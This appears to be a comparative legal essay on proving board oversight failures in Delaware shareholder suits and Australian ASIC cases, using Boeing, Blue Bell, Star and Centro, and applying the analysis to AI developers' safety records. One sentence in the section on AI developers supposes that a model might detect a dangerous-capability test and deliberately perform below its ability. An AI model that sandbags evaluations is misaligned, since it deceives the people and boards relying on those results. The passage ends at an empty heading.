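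The shareholders also wanted informal records of private board sessions for which no separate minutes existed. Magistrate Mitchell refused this too, reasoning that a gap in the minutes does not prove that other records exist or that the shareholders need them. Mitchell did order Dayforce to produce financial forecasts that the board had reviewed at four meetings. In *Another "Minute About Minutes"*, Renck (2026), a corporate lawyer, observes that under older precedent such gaps might well have given shareholders access to the informal records.

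Dayforce had produced 54 documents, compared with Boeing's 44,100. This difference does not measure the amendment's effect, because a merger is a much narrower subject than the safety of an aircraft. But a shareholder would now struggle to obtain documents like the executives' talking points in the Boeing case, because executives had circulated them among themselves.

The wording of the list also creates a problem for oversight cases. Board papers qualify if the board received them in connection with "actions taken", but the complaint in an oversight case is often that the board took none. If directors received an alarming safety report and did nothing, the company could argue that the list does not cover the report. A shareholder could reply that formally noting a report is an action, or that the minutes make no sense without it. Mitchell's order on the forecasts helps the shareholder only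 a little, because that board did eventually act by selling the company.

The amendment may also weaken the inference that a board did not discuss safety if its records don't mention it. Directors could now argue that they discussed safety in emails the shareholder had no right to see, so the absence of those emails proves nothing. But a company that redacts a passage as unrelated to safety can hardly claim later that the passage shows its board discussing safety.

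### What ASIC can compel

Under the Australian Securities and Investments Commission Act 2001, ASIC can start an investigation without a court's permission when it has reason to suspect a breach of company law. It can then order the company, or anyone else who holds relevant documents, to produce them, including minutes, emails and internal messages. It can also summon anyone it reasonably believes has relevant information and question them under oath, in private, with their lawyer present. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence. People can still withhold confidential legal advice, so a company that sends its safety reviews through its lawyers may be able to withhold some of them.

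A director cannot refuse to answer on the ground that the answer might lead to a prosecution or a penalty. But if the director makes that objection before answering, ASIC cannot use the answer as evidence against them in a criminal trial or a penalty case, except one about lying in the examination. Lawyers therefore commonly advise their clients to say "privilege" before each answer.

The protection covers what the director says but not the documents they hand over, and ASIC can use the answers to find other evidence. Suppose a director admits under oath that they read an engineer's emailed warning in March. ASIC could not use the admission to prove that the director knew, but it could demand the email and use that instead. It may also give a transcript to the lawyer of someone suing in good faith over the same events, so a private plaintiff can sometimes benefit from ASIC's work.

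### The right to stay silent in court

Once ASIC sues for a civil penalty, the directors have a stronger protection, the privilege against exposure to a penalty. Under this common-law rule, people need not help to prove a case that could end in a penalty against them, so ASIC cannot make a director testify or hand over documents through discovery. Judges may also let directors hold back their evidence, and parts of their defence, until ASIC has finished presenting its case. The company cannot claim this privilege, so ASIC can still obtain its records.

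In 2004 Australia's High Court applied the rule to two former directors of One.Tel, a failed telephone company. ASIC wanted them banned from managing companies. The court held that a ban was a penalty, so they did not have to give discovery. Parliament removed the privilege for bans in 2007 but kept it for financial penalties. Because ASIC usually asks for both, directors can generally still rely on it.

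There is a reasonable case for the privilege, because a civil penalty resembles a fine and the state has already had the chance to question the director in private under threat of prosecution. But the privilege makes oversight cases harder for ASIC to prove, since so much depends on what a director understood. ASIC has to work this out from documents and other witnesses, as it did when Star's non-executive directors chose not to testify.

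Minutes therefore carry great weight in Australia too. Mallesons notes that signed minutes are evidence of what happened at a meeting unless someone proves otherwise, and that knowingly falsifying them is an offence. In Delaware, thin minutes can allow a shareholder's suit to proceed because the plaintiff gets favourable inferences at the start. ASIC gets no such inferences and must prove its case at trial, so thin minutes may leave it without enough evidence.

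| Evidence | Delaware shareholder | ASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes and board papers | Before suing, by demand | Before suing, by notice |
| Emails and internal messages | Rarely before suing; through discovery if the complaint survives | Before suing, by notice |
| Directors' sworn answers | Only if the complaint survives | Before suing, but largely unusable against directors who claim privilege |
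| Directors' testimony at trial | Compulsory, unless it could incriminate them | Only if they choose to give it |

### Speed, cost and secrecy

Both routes are slow. After their first demand, the Dayforce shareholders waited more than ten months for a ruling that dealt only with documents. Boeing's second crash was in March 2019, and the court approved a settlement with the directors three years later. In the Star case, ASIC sued in December 2022 and did not get a ruling on liability until March 2026. Mallesons mentions another ASIC case against directors in which the judgment was still outstanding more than two years after the trial.

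Shareholders' lawyers pay up front for the search for evidence, so a company can discourage them by making every document expensive to obtain. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has a public budget, but suing a whole board is still risky because Australian courts normally order the losing side to pay much of the winner's legal costs.

The public may learn little from either investigation. Delaware companies can require that the records they produce stay confidential, and ASIC conducts its examinations in private. If ASIC drops the matter, the evidence usually stays in its files. Much more comes out once a case reaches court. The Boeing complaint and Zurn's opinion gave the public a detailed account of the board's failings without a trial. Justice Lee's ruling on liability in the Star case runs to more than 1,950 paragraphs and sets out what the directors received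 and when. A settlement in Delaware tends to end the disclosure before directors have to answer questions under oath.

### Reading an AI developer's records

The reports Boeing's board received before the door-plug accident are a useful guide to the records an AI developer might hold. Zurn lists a register of safety risks, incident reports (meant to reach the board or its safety committee within about 24 hours), updates on concerns raised by employees, and special reports on problems that needed attention. An AI developer's equivalents would include tests of whether a model can help build weapons or evade human control, risk reports written before a release, incident logs, and the minutes of whichever committee reviews them.

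A shareholder has the best chance of obtaining papers that reached the board. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns and to share those concerns with officers and directors at least every quarter. This should create a regular record at board level, although a company might argue that a board which merely received the concerns took no "action". Before suing, a shareholder usually could not get the raw test results or the engineers' messages about them.

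Section 220 covers the records of subsidiaries that a company controls, but not those of its parent. An Alphabet shareholder could therefore ask for formal records of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. An investor in OpenAI Group would have no clear right to the minutes of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee unless OpenAI Group's own board had received them. Section 220 does not apply to SpaceX because it is a Texas company.

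ASIC's staff specialise in companies and financial markets, and shareholders' lawyers specialise in litigation, so both would need to hire experts to interpret a model's test results. Some documents would need little interpretation. For example, any lawyer could see the importance of a report to the board that a model had exceeded the company's own risk limit. A reassuring result is harder to judge. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities might mean that the model lacks them, that the testers failed to bring them out, or that the model detected the test and deliberately performed below its ability.

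The engineers who ran the test are the best people to explain such a result. ASIC could question them under oath before deciding whether to sue. A shareholder would have to hope that one of them spoke publicly, or had left the company and was willing to talk. But most of these engineers work in the United States, where ASIC's notices have no direct force. ASIC would have to start with evidence held by the developer's Australian office, or ask the US Securities and Exchange Commission to gather evidence for it under agreements designed mainly for securities cases.

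## Proving an oversight failure in a Delaware shareholder suit

A shareholder who has obtained the board's records must then use them to show bad faith. Even if people died because of the directors' neglect, the complaint must allege facts suggesting that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

### The test for bad faith

Until 1996, Delaware directors could largely wait for signs of trouble. In a 1963 case about price-fixing at the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers, the state's Supreme Court held that directors with no grounds for suspicion did not need a "corporate system of espionage" to catch employees breaking the law. In the 1996 Caremark case, which concerned illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to the company, Chancellor Allen said that directors had a duty to have a reporting system. He based this duty on the board's need for timely information, as Bubb and Cohen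 explain in *Splitting Caremark's Atom* (2026). Directors could choose the details of the system and would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a system at all.

Delaware's Supreme Court turned this into a two-part test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors act in bad faith if they do either of the following:

- completely fail to set up any system for reporting or controlling risks;
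- set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they do not learn of problems needing their attention.

Judges usually consider ignored warnings, or "red flags", under the second part. Both parts require shareholders to show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. The shareholders in *Stone* could not show this. Their bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million because its employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering, but the board had approved procedures for complying with that law and received regular reports on them.

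Directors also act in bad faith if they knowingly have the company break the law for profit. Few boards put such a plan in writing, so shareholders have to infer it from other decisions. Hill and Shapira describe a 2023 case about Walmart's sales of opioids. The company had a programme for preventing illegal sales, but it gave pharmacists large bonuses for attracting opioid customers and spent far too little on monitoring. The judge relied on those incentives when refusing to dismiss the case.

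### Why carelessness is not enough

In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court alarmed directors by holding a board liable for approving a merger without informing itself properly, even though the buyer was paying well above the market price. The legislature responded the next year by allowing exculpation clauses. Miller wrote in *A Modest Proposal for Fixing Delaware's Broken Duty of Care* (2010) that virtually every public company in Delaware had adopted one. Such a clause protects directors from damages even for gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. Shareholders can still ask for a court order.

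Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care. In *Stone*, the Supreme Court moved it to the duty of loyalty. These clauses therefore cannot bar oversight claims, but the claims are limited to deliberate neglect.

An exculpation clause can end a case before the court decides whether the directors were careless. If the complaint alleges only carelessness, directors protected by the clause are unlikely to owe damages. The court will therefore regard them as able to judge the claim impartially, and it will dismiss the suit if the shareholders did not first ask the board to bring it.

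Most oversight cases effectively end when the judge decides whether to dismiss them, because defendants who lose at that stage usually settle. The two best-known shareholder victories, over Blue Bell's ice cream and Boeing's 737 Max, were decisions on dismissal, made without a trial and based on what a judge could infer from the records.

### Contaminated ice cream at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States, had plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama. From 2009, federal and state inspectors repeatedly found poor hygiene at these plants. At the Texas plant, condensation from a pipe dripped into cartons waiting to be filled, and on a later visit inspectors found a spider near the ingredients. The company had five positive tests for listeria, a potentially deadly bacterium, in 2013 and ten more in 2014.

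Managers knew about these results but, judging by the minutes, the directors did not. The board met on 29 January 2014, days after a laboratory twice reported signs of listeria at the Oklahoma plant, and neither report appears in the minutes. The only reference to sanitation that year came in September, when a manager told the board that an outside audit had gone well.

In February 2015 Texas officials told Blue Bell they had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. The directors heard about the problem only when the company began a limited recall the following week. They left the response to management, and in March they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and his staff. By the time Blue Bell recalled all its products in April, its ice cream had made eight people ill, three of whom died. The company closed all its plants, laid off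 more than a third of its workforce and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment on terms that diluted existing shareholders.

A lower court dismissed the oversight claim. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, used an outside laboratory and underwent regular government inspections, and its managers reported to the board on operations. The judge thought the shareholder was really complaining about how well this system had worked.

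Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that decision. Chief Justice Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, distinguished the managers' precautions from the board's oversight. Food regulations mostly told managers what to do, so complying with them did not show that the directors had arranged to hear about safety. Nor did general talk about operations, which is likely to come up at any company's board meetings. From the records, Strine inferred that the board had:

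- no committee responsible for food safety;
- no regular time set aside to discuss it;
- no requirement that managers pass on important safety reports.

The last step was to connect the missing system to the directors' state of mind. Blue Bell made almost nothing but ice cream, so Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" to the company. If a board makes no effort to learn about a danger that obvious, a judge can infer that it has not tried in good faith to do its job. Strine stressed that he was assessing whether the directors had tried to create a system, not how effective a board's system was.

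The same ruling revived a separate claim against two executives. To pursue it, the shareholder had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's 15 votes. The lower court had counted only seven. Strine counted an eighth, that of W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the family that ran Blue Bell. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him.

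### Boeing's two crashes and the door plug

Boeing had fitted the 737 Max with software that could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A Lion Air 737 Max crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 Max crashed the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The D&O Diary (2021) explains that the shareholders' case succeeded on both parts of the test because the board had no proper means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the two crashes.

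On the first part, Vice Chancellor Zurn held in 2021 that it was not enough for Boeing's directors to have an audit committee responsible for risk in general. Bubb and Cohen note that the committee's mandate left out airplane safety and that it concentrated on financial risk. As at Blue Bell, the directors heard about safety when managers chose to raise it. They could not satisfy their own duty by relying on engineers and federal regulators to check the aircraft.

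The Lion Air crash was itself a red flag. A careful board would have wanted to know whether the aircraft was safe to keep flying, but Boeing's directors largely accepted management's assurances that it was. After the second crash, the lead director, David Calhoun, told reporters that the board had met very quickly after the first and had considered grounding the aircraft, but the company's records did not support these claims. The court treated the false statements as evidence of bad faith, because a director who publicly claims credit for safety measures the board never took presumably knows that it should have taken them.

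Boeing then settled and created a much more elaborate system of oversight, which helped its directors when shareholders sued again over the door plug. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and had not put them back. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. This time the directors had received so many reports on manufacturing problems that the shareholders spent 95 pages of their complaint reciting them and argued that nearly every one was a red flag.

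Zurn rejected this argument in August 2026, partly because it would make thorough reporting look like disloyalty. To count as a red flag, a warning had to reach the directors and be so clear that ignoring it would show conscious disregard of duty. It also had to concern a problem similar to the one that later caused the harm. Reports about debris left inside aircraft, for example, had no apparent connection with the missing bolts.

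A more troubling group of reports concerned employees who had been certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly. In 2023, management reported that its efforts to stop this had "not yet" produced meaningful improvement. Zurn found no bad faith because management was still working on the problem. This is generous to directors, since it suggests that a board can watch a safety problem persist for years without much risk of liability as long as managers keep presenting plans to fix it.

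### Why the Citigroup and SolarWinds claims failed

Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages in the financial crisis. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed the growing danger. Chancellor Chandler dismissed the oversight claim in 2009. The board had a committee for audit and risk, and the shareholders identified no particular defect in its work. The warnings they cited were about the mortgage market in general, not Citigroup's own position in it.

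Chandler's broader reason was that oversight of fraud and other lawbreaking is "fundamentally different" from oversight of business risk. Directors may not let the company break the law, but deciding which lawful risks are worth taking is a central part of their job. He did not rule out a claim about business risk in some extreme case.

The SolarWinds case arose after hackers linked to Russia hid malicious code in an update to the company's network-management software, which went to thousands of customers, including US government agencies. Shareholders complained that the full board had received no briefing specifically about cybersecurity. Vice Chancellor Glasscock dismissed the case in 2022, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal the next year. He found that having committees responsible for cybersecurity was enough, even if their reporting was poor. SolarWinds was also the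 victim of a crime, and he reasoned that how hard a company should work to prevent crimes against it is a business decision where no law specifies what it must do.

SolarWinds had made committees responsible for cybersecurity, whereas Boeing's audit committee had no mandate to oversee airplane safety. The two boards differed in this respect even though their arrangements may seem similarly general and cybersecurity was surely as central to SolarWinds as airplane safety was to Boeing.

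### Oversight by officers at McDonald's

In most of these cases, managers knew more than the directors. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers owe an oversight duty too, though shareholders still have to prove bad faith. McDonald's shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, alleging that he ignored sexual harassment and committed it himself. An officer's duty usually covers only the part of the business that the officer runs, and it includes reporting serious warnings to superiors or the board.

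Exculpation clauses protect officers less than they protect directors. Since 2022 Delaware companies have been able to exculpate senior officers, but not in suits brought on the company's behalf. A shareholder can therefore add a claim for gross negligence against an officer, but the claim belongs to the company, and the directors can generally decide whether to pursue it if they are not themselves at risk.

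In March 2023 Laster dismissed the McDonald's shareholders' claims against the directors because the directors had responded to the warnings about harassment. The shareholders then had no basis for bypassing the board, so their claim against Fairhurst, an officer, failed as well. In the first Boeing case, Zurn also dismissed the claims against the officers, though she let those against the directors proceed. The extension of the duty to officers is likely to matter most when someone else, such as a new owner or a bankruptcy trustee, takes control of the company's claims.

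### Whether the company must have broken the law

Bubb and Cohen argue that Delaware's courts in practice require that the company broke the law and that the neglected risk was central to its business. Allen required neither. They trace these limits to the courts' merging of two purposes: protecting shareholders from inattentive directors and getting companies to obey the law. The first would justify monitoring any serious risk, even a lawful one, and the second would justify monitoring important legal duties even when breaking them cost the company little. Because the courts combine the two, they allow claims mainly where both apply.

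The main cases fit this description, but they also fit a simpler one.

| Case | Lawbreaking by the company at issue? | Risk central to the business? | Board-level oversight? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stone* (2006) | Yes | Not the deciding issue | Yes | Dismissed |
| Citigroup (2009) | No | Yes | Yes | Dismissed |
| *Marchand* (2019) | Yes | Yes | None | Proceeded |
| Boeing, crashes (2021) | Yes | Yes | None for safety before the first crash | Proceeded against directors |
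| SolarWinds (2022) | No | Yes | Yes, through committees | Dismissed |
| McDonald's directors (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and they responded | Dismissed |
| Boeing, door plug (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dismissed |

The board had some relevant oversight in every dismissed case and none in either successful case. The best test of Bubb and Cohen's theory would be a case in which directors had made no attempt to monitor an enormous but lawful danger facing their company. None of these seven cases had those facts. Bubb and Cohen accept that Chandler could have dismissed the Citigroup claim without distinguishing between legal and business risk.

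Every successful claim that a board lacked a reporting system has concerned legal compliance. In a 2023 case about the insurer ProAssurance, Vice Chancellor Will held that directors who receive a warning about only business risk may decide whether and how to respond.

The rule is not quite settled. Strine described the oversight duty as covering a company's operations and finances as well as its legal compliance. In the door-plug ruling, Zurn quoted one precedent under which a red flag may be a sign of lawbreaking or other serious harm to the company, and another that requires an obvious legal violation. A shareholder could argue that totally neglecting a danger that involves no lawbreaking shows bad faith, but would be asking the court to go further than any Delaware court has.

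Bubb and Cohen use Silicon Valley Bank to show what such a case might look like. Before it collapsed in 2023, the bank spent eight months without a chief risk officer while heavily exposed to changes in interest rates. A Federal Reserve review found no evidence that managers had made the full board aware that a key measure of this risk had exceeded the bank's limits for years. But buying long-term bonds and not hedging the interest-rate risk were lawful business decisions. Shareholders would have had a much better chance of winning if the board had overlooked fraud in the same way. This difference could matter for AI developers, whose most dangerous decisions may also be lawful.

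Shareholders do not always have to show that a risk was central to the company. Laster explained in the McDonald's case that this requirement is a way of inferring bad faith. If directors have no system for monitoring a central legal risk, a judge may infer that they did not try to oversee it. For a less important risk, the shareholder needs evidence beyond the missing system that the neglect was deliberate. The risk need not be central if a serious warning reached the directors.

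This gives boards a reason not to look too closely at secondary risks. Directors who set up a reporting system may receive a warning that they cannot lawfully ignore, while those who never set one up will probably leave no evidence that they knew anything was wrong. Bubb and Cohen object that the legal incentive to monitor is weakest where it would be most useful, since a company already has good commercial reasons to prevent violations that threaten its main product.

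Roy Shapira takes a more favourable view of the case law. In *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025), he treats the decisions as one coherent duty with a single standard, bad faith. He and Hill identify three ways to infer bad faith: the board had no system for a central risk, it ignored clear warnings, or it approved a business plan that put profit ahead of the law. Each addresses a different way directors tolerate misconduct. For example, the first discourages them from staying ignorant, and the second makes it harder for them to ignore repeated offences.

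Shapira's account explains fairly well why judges applying the same test look for different facts in different cases. Bubb and Cohen reply that he lists several purposes without saying which should prevail when they conflict. They point to a recent disagreement over sexual harassment by company leaders. In December 2025 Will held that one director's harassment of employees was a matter for employment law and did not breach his duty to the company. Weeks later Chancellor McCormick declined to follow her in another case, reasoning that a leader who abuses employees misuses the company's resources. Delaware's Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

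The choice between these theories makes only a limited difference for catastrophic risk. Hill and Shapira also describe the oversight duty as a duty to prevent and remedy lawbreaking. Even if Shapira is right that the case law is coherent, it offers little protection against a danger that no law forbids.

### Arguments for and against requiring bad faith

Defenders of the high standard most often argue that a judge who knows a disaster happened may mistake bad luck for poor oversight. After an aircraft has crashed, an earlier warning looks obvious, although the directors may have seen it among hundreds of others. Hindsight is a particular problem in judging business risks, because a sensible gamble can lose a great deal of money.

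Allen also thought that a demanding test would help companies recruit good directors. A single disaster can cost a large company billions of dollars, far more than most non-executive directors own. If directors had to pay for honest mistakes, capable people might refuse to serve. Those who did serve might become too cautious, because they would bear the losses from a failed project but receive little of the profit from a successful one. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so they may want each one to take more risks.

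Arlen adds that courts lack the information to judge whether a company is doing the right amount to prevent misconduct. If directors had to pay whenever misconduct came to light, they would spend too much on prevention and have a strong reason not to discover or report violations.

Bubb and Cohen accept that hindsight is a danger but think it is less serious in oversight cases. A court can ask whether anyone was responsible for monitoring the risk, whether the relevant committee met, and whether the directors read its reports, without deciding whether the bank should have bought the bonds. Judges can answer these questions from records made at the time. They already do so when the risk is that the company will break the law, and it is hard to see why hindsight should stop them when the risk comes from lawful business.

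Federal banking law offers some support for this view. It lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which takes over failed banks, sue their directors and officers for gross negligence. In October 2025 a federal judge let such claims over Silicon Valley Bank proceed. The case has not yet shown that a court can assess the evidence fairly, and it concerns particular decisions as well as poor monitoring. But American law already allows a less demanding test for one industry where failures can do widespread damage.

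The concern about recruiting directors is a stronger argument against abolishing exculpation clauses than against changing the standard of conduct. Bubb and Cohen would let courts review the monitoring of business risk for gross negligence while keeping exculpation for directors who had not acted in bad faith. Few directors would pay damages, but a court could still find that a board had failed in its duty. Miller doubts that criticism without liability achieves much, since lawyers are unlikely to bring cases that offer no prospect of a fee.

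Requiring proof of what directors knew also perversely favors inattentive boards. A board that notices a gap in its reporting and does nothing may be liable, while one that never notices the gap can plead ignorance. *Marchand* reduces this problem by letting judges infer bad faith from the absence of an oversight system, but only for central legal risks.

Arlen would keep the bad-faith standard but make the duty more precise. Directors would have to ensure that they were told about suspected misconduct the company had detected, at least where the law protects an especially important public interest, such as preventing deaths. They would also have to oversee the investigation of serious cases themselves. A court could enforce these duties without designing the company's whole safety programme. Shareholders could also prove bad faith more easily, because a director who knew that the board had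 to receive such reports but never asked for one could hardly claim to have misjudged how much oversight was necessary.

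## Proving an oversight failure in an Australian civil-penalty case

ASIC has to prove only that a director was careless, whereas shareholders suing in Delaware have to prove bad faith. This should make a breach much easier to prove in Australia, but ASIC still lost against all seven of Star's non-executive directors.

### A reasonable person in the same job

Section 180(1) requires directors and officers to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use if they held the same office and had the same responsibilities in a company in the same circumstances. The test is objective, as Lander & Rogers' *Cassimatis v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* explains, so a director who sincerely believed they were doing enough can still be in breach. But the court imagines a reasonable person in that director's position, so the standard varies a good deal between people on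 the same board. Mallesons' *The business judgment rule gets another run*, a note on a different case, lists some of the things a court considers, including the director's experience and skills, how the directors divided their work, and the company's systems for reporting information.

Courts expect more care from executives, who see the business every day, from people with relevant training, and from anyone directing a dangerous business. According to Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board*, Justice Lee called a casino a "singularly high-risk context" and thought its directors should recognise this. Every director has a core duty to take reasonable steps to be able to guide and monitor management. Non-executive directors do not have to run the company, but they cannot simply wait for managers to raise problems.

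### Weighing a foreseeable risk

A reasonable director responds to foreseeable risks of harm to the company. ASIC must identify the harm, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, and show that a reasonable director would have foreseen it at the time. Ashurst points out that it is easy to show that a casino may suffer if it breaks the law on money laundering, but harder to show that a particular board decision, such as giving a customer more credit, creates a foreseeable risk of that harm. This difference caused ASIC trouble in the Star case.

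The court weighs the likelihood and size of the harm against the benefit the company could expect. Suppose a product should earn a company $50 million but has a 1% chance of failing in a way that costs the company $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, twice what the product should earn, so a reasonable director would want precautions even though the failure will probably never happen. Judges do not do this calculation, and directors rarely have such clear figures, but directors may still need to attend to an unlikely harm if it is large enough.

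Directors also need only respond in proportion to the risk. Mallesons summarises the duty as a duty to act when the risks of a course of action outweigh its benefits, and then only as far as is reasonably practicable. Several of ASIC's allegations in the Star case failed on this point because ASIC overstated how close Star was to losing its casino licences, or claimed that a reasonable director would have cut off customers when the judge thought a milder response would have been reasonable.

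### How strong the evidence must be

ASIC must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that its account is more likely than not to be true. Under section 140 of the Evidence Act, the judge must also consider how serious the allegations are, so a judge will want stronger evidence before finding a breach that could end someone's career than in an ordinary dispute over a debt. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) described ASIC's burden against Star's non-executive directors as a "heavy persuasive onus".

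The judge also holds ASIC to the allegations in its written claim, deciding whether the director committed those particular breaches rather than assessing the quality of the board in general. In oversight cases, the fault is often a habit of not asking questions, but ASIC has to identify dates on which a reasonable director would have done something specific.

ASIC does not need to prove that a breach caused a loss, which can be very difficult to do. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, Lee (2026) accepted that Bekier, Star's chief executive, had exposed the company to serious legal and reputational risks. But he was not satisfied that Bekier's breaches had caused all the damage the company later suffered.

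### Why the business judgment rule does not cover a failure to monitor

Directors can defend themselves under section 180 by relying on the business judgment rule. The Chairman's Red Blog (2015) sets out its conditions. The directors must have:

- made the judgment in good faith and for a proper purpose;
- had no material personal interest in the matter;
- informed themselves about it to the extent they reasonably believed appropriate;
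- rationally believed that the judgment was in the company's best interests.

Delaware's courts presume that directors made a decision properly, and the plaintiff has to show otherwise. In Australia, directors who rely on the business judgment rule have to prove that they meet its conditions, as three directors of Mariner Corporation did in 2015.

The business judgment rule protects only judgments. If directors study a risky project and approve it, the rule may protect them when the project fails. A failure to monitor usually involves no judgment, because nobody on the board considered the matter. For this reason, Justice Austin said in a 2009 case about One.Tel's collapse that the rule did not cover directors' oversight duties, which include monitoring the company's affairs and keeping up with its financial position.

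Bekier tried to use the rule to defend his handling of Star's gambling promoters. A deliberate decision to do nothing can qualify, but he gave evidence that he had not considered the matter, according to Mallesons. The judge also thought he could not have been properly informed when he had failed to share important information with the board.

A board could perhaps get some protection by consciously deciding how it monitors a risk. If directors took advice and chose to receive safety reports quarterly rather than monthly, that would look like a business judgment, but ignoring the reports when they arrived would not.

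### What every director must do personally

The leading case on directors' personal attention concerned Centro, a group of listed companies and trusts that owned shopping centres. On 6 September 2007, its board approved annual accounts containing large errors. In one part of the group, according to Mondaq's *The Centro decision*, the accounts did not disclose A$1.5 billion of short-term debts or US$1.75 billion of guarantees for an associated company's short-term debts. Short-term debts must be repaid or refinanced within a year, so these errors made Centro look much safer than it was. A few months later, Centro had serious trouble refinancing these debts.

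In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey*, Justice Middleton (2011) held that Centro's chief executive and all six non-executive directors had breached section 180, even though they had relied on the company's finance staff and outside auditors, who had not corrected the errors in its accounts. Each director had to read and understand the accounts, compare them with what they knew about the company, and ask about anything that looked wrong. They did not need an accountant's expertise, but they had to know what a short-term debt was. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2011), the judge said that a director is "not an ornament" and should have a questioning mind.

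The Centro directors complained about the amount of paper they received, and Justice Middleton replied that a board can control how much it receives. Star's non-executives made a similar argument. Some of their board packs ran to hundreds of pages and arrived minutes before the meeting, but Justice Lee did not accept this as an excuse for not reading them. He also thought that using artificial intelligence to summarise board papers could help under a formal policy, but that directors still have to read the papers and exercise their own judgment.

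*Healey* is a weaker precedent for safety oversight than these statements suggest. Australian law requires directors to approve the accounts, so they could not leave the task to others. They also knew, or should have known, about the missing debts from other information they had received. No general rule requires boards to approve safety reports in the same way, and in many oversight cases the directors argue that nobody told them about the danger. The consequences in *Healey* were also mild. According to Bright Law's *Centro directors penalty (ASIC v Healey)*, the non-executives faced only declarations that they had broken the law and orders to pay costs.

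### Legal and reputational harm

In the 2016 *Cassimatis* ruling, the court treated damage to a company's legal position and reputation as harm to the company. The two directors, Emmanuel and Julie Cassimatis, appealed. Their firm, Storm Financial, had promoted a strategy of borrowing heavily to invest to its clients.

The case was a good test of section 180 because the directors were not accused of disloyalty or bad faith. In their appeal to the Federal Court of Australia, *Cassimatis v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2020), the directors described it as the only case in which ASIC had relied on section 180 and no other directors' duty. The judges upheld the ruling by two to one. Being the only shareholders did not help the couple, because shareholders cannot excuse a breach of section 180 by agreeing to the risk.

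According to Ashurst, Justice Lee drew on the *Cassimatis* appeal judgment in the Star case and held that ASIC can succeed without showing that the company broke any law, though such a breach may be relevant. A company can also break the law without its directors having been careless.

This makes Australia's duty broader than Delaware's in an important way. In a case like Silicon Valley Bank's, where the neglected risk came from lawful business, an Australian court could ask whether a reasonable director would have monitored such a large risk to the bank. The directors could argue that buying the bonds was a business judgment, but this would not excuse them for failing to monitor the bonds afterwards.

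### Stepping-stone cases

ASIC often proves that the company broke the law, although it need not. In a stepping-stone case, ASIC first shows a breach by the company, such as misleading its investors. It then argues that a director carelessly let this happen and so exposed the company to penalties, lawsuits or bad publicity. For example, Mallesons' *Oversight Annual digest of cases against directors commenced or concluded in 2025* (2026) describes the case against the former managing director of iSignthis. The court penalised him both for exposing the company to liability over its disclosures to the stock exchange and for being knowingly involved in the disclosure breaches.

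The difference between these two findings explains why stepping-stone cases are controversial. The Corporations Act already makes people liable for involvement in many kinds of company breach, but ASIC must prove that the person knew the essential facts, whereas a stepping-stone case requires only carelessness. Critics object that ASIC can use section 180 to make directors liable, in effect, for the company's wrongs without proving the knowledge that Parliament required. Almost any breach could harm a company, so the stepping-stone argument has no obvious limit.

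The usual view is that directors are liable for their own carelessness. In a 2006 case, Justice Brereton said that directors' statutory duties do not include a general obligation to make the company obey the law. ASIC must still show that harm to the company was foreseeable and that a reasonable director would have done more to prevent it, given the burden of doing so. A director who took sensible precautions should win even if an employee broke the law.

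This answer is good in principle, but a judge who has just found that the company broke an important law may find it hard to believe that a careful director would have let it happen. The problem did not arise in the Star case because ASIC did not sue Star itself, and its claims did not depend on proving an actual or likely breach by the company, according to Mallesons.

### Money laundering risks at Star

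Star ran casinos in Sydney and Queensland. It earned a lot of money from junkets, which are businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino and often lend them money to bet. Junkets can help criminals launder money by turning illegal cash into chips and then into apparent winnings. Star's largest junket was Suncity, run by Alvin Chau. According to ASIC, Star's annual turnover from Suncity rose from about A$2.1 billion to A$5.9 billion between the 2017 and 2019 financial years.

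Suncity had its own gaming room, Salon 95, at the Sydney casino. In 2018 staff there saw large quantities of cash and improper exchanges of cash for chips. Star responded with new rules and warning letters. In May that year the accounting firm KPMG reported that Star faced high money-laundering risks and had no documented method for assessing the risks from junkets. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Star Decision* explains that the board received only summaries, which left out key findings.

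Star also misled its bank, National Australia Bank. China UnionPay did not allow its payment cards to be used for gambling. Between 2013 and 2019, Star let customers use these cards at the bank's terminals to withdraw more than A$900 million to gamble with, and disguised the transactions as hotel and entertainment expenses. The bank asked about the transactions several times, and Star wrote back about hotels, restaurants and tourism without mentioning gambling.

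ASIC sued 11 people, including everyone on the board.

| Defendant | Main allegations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | Did not act on warnings about junkets and bank cards, or tell the board enough | In breach on Suncity, the KPMG reports and the cards; cleared on other claims |
| Paula Martin, general counsel and later chief legal and risk officer | Did not tell the board about Suncity; approved a misleading email to the bank | In breach on every claim |
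| Gregory Hawkins, chief casino officer | Approved a new agreement with Suncity; did not tell the board what he knew | Admitted breaches before trial |
| Harry Theodore, chief financial officer | Did not stop the misleading email | Admitted a breach before trial |
| Seven non-executive directors | Approved more credit for two junket operators without further checks; missed warnings | Cleared |

### Why the chief executive and general counsel were liable

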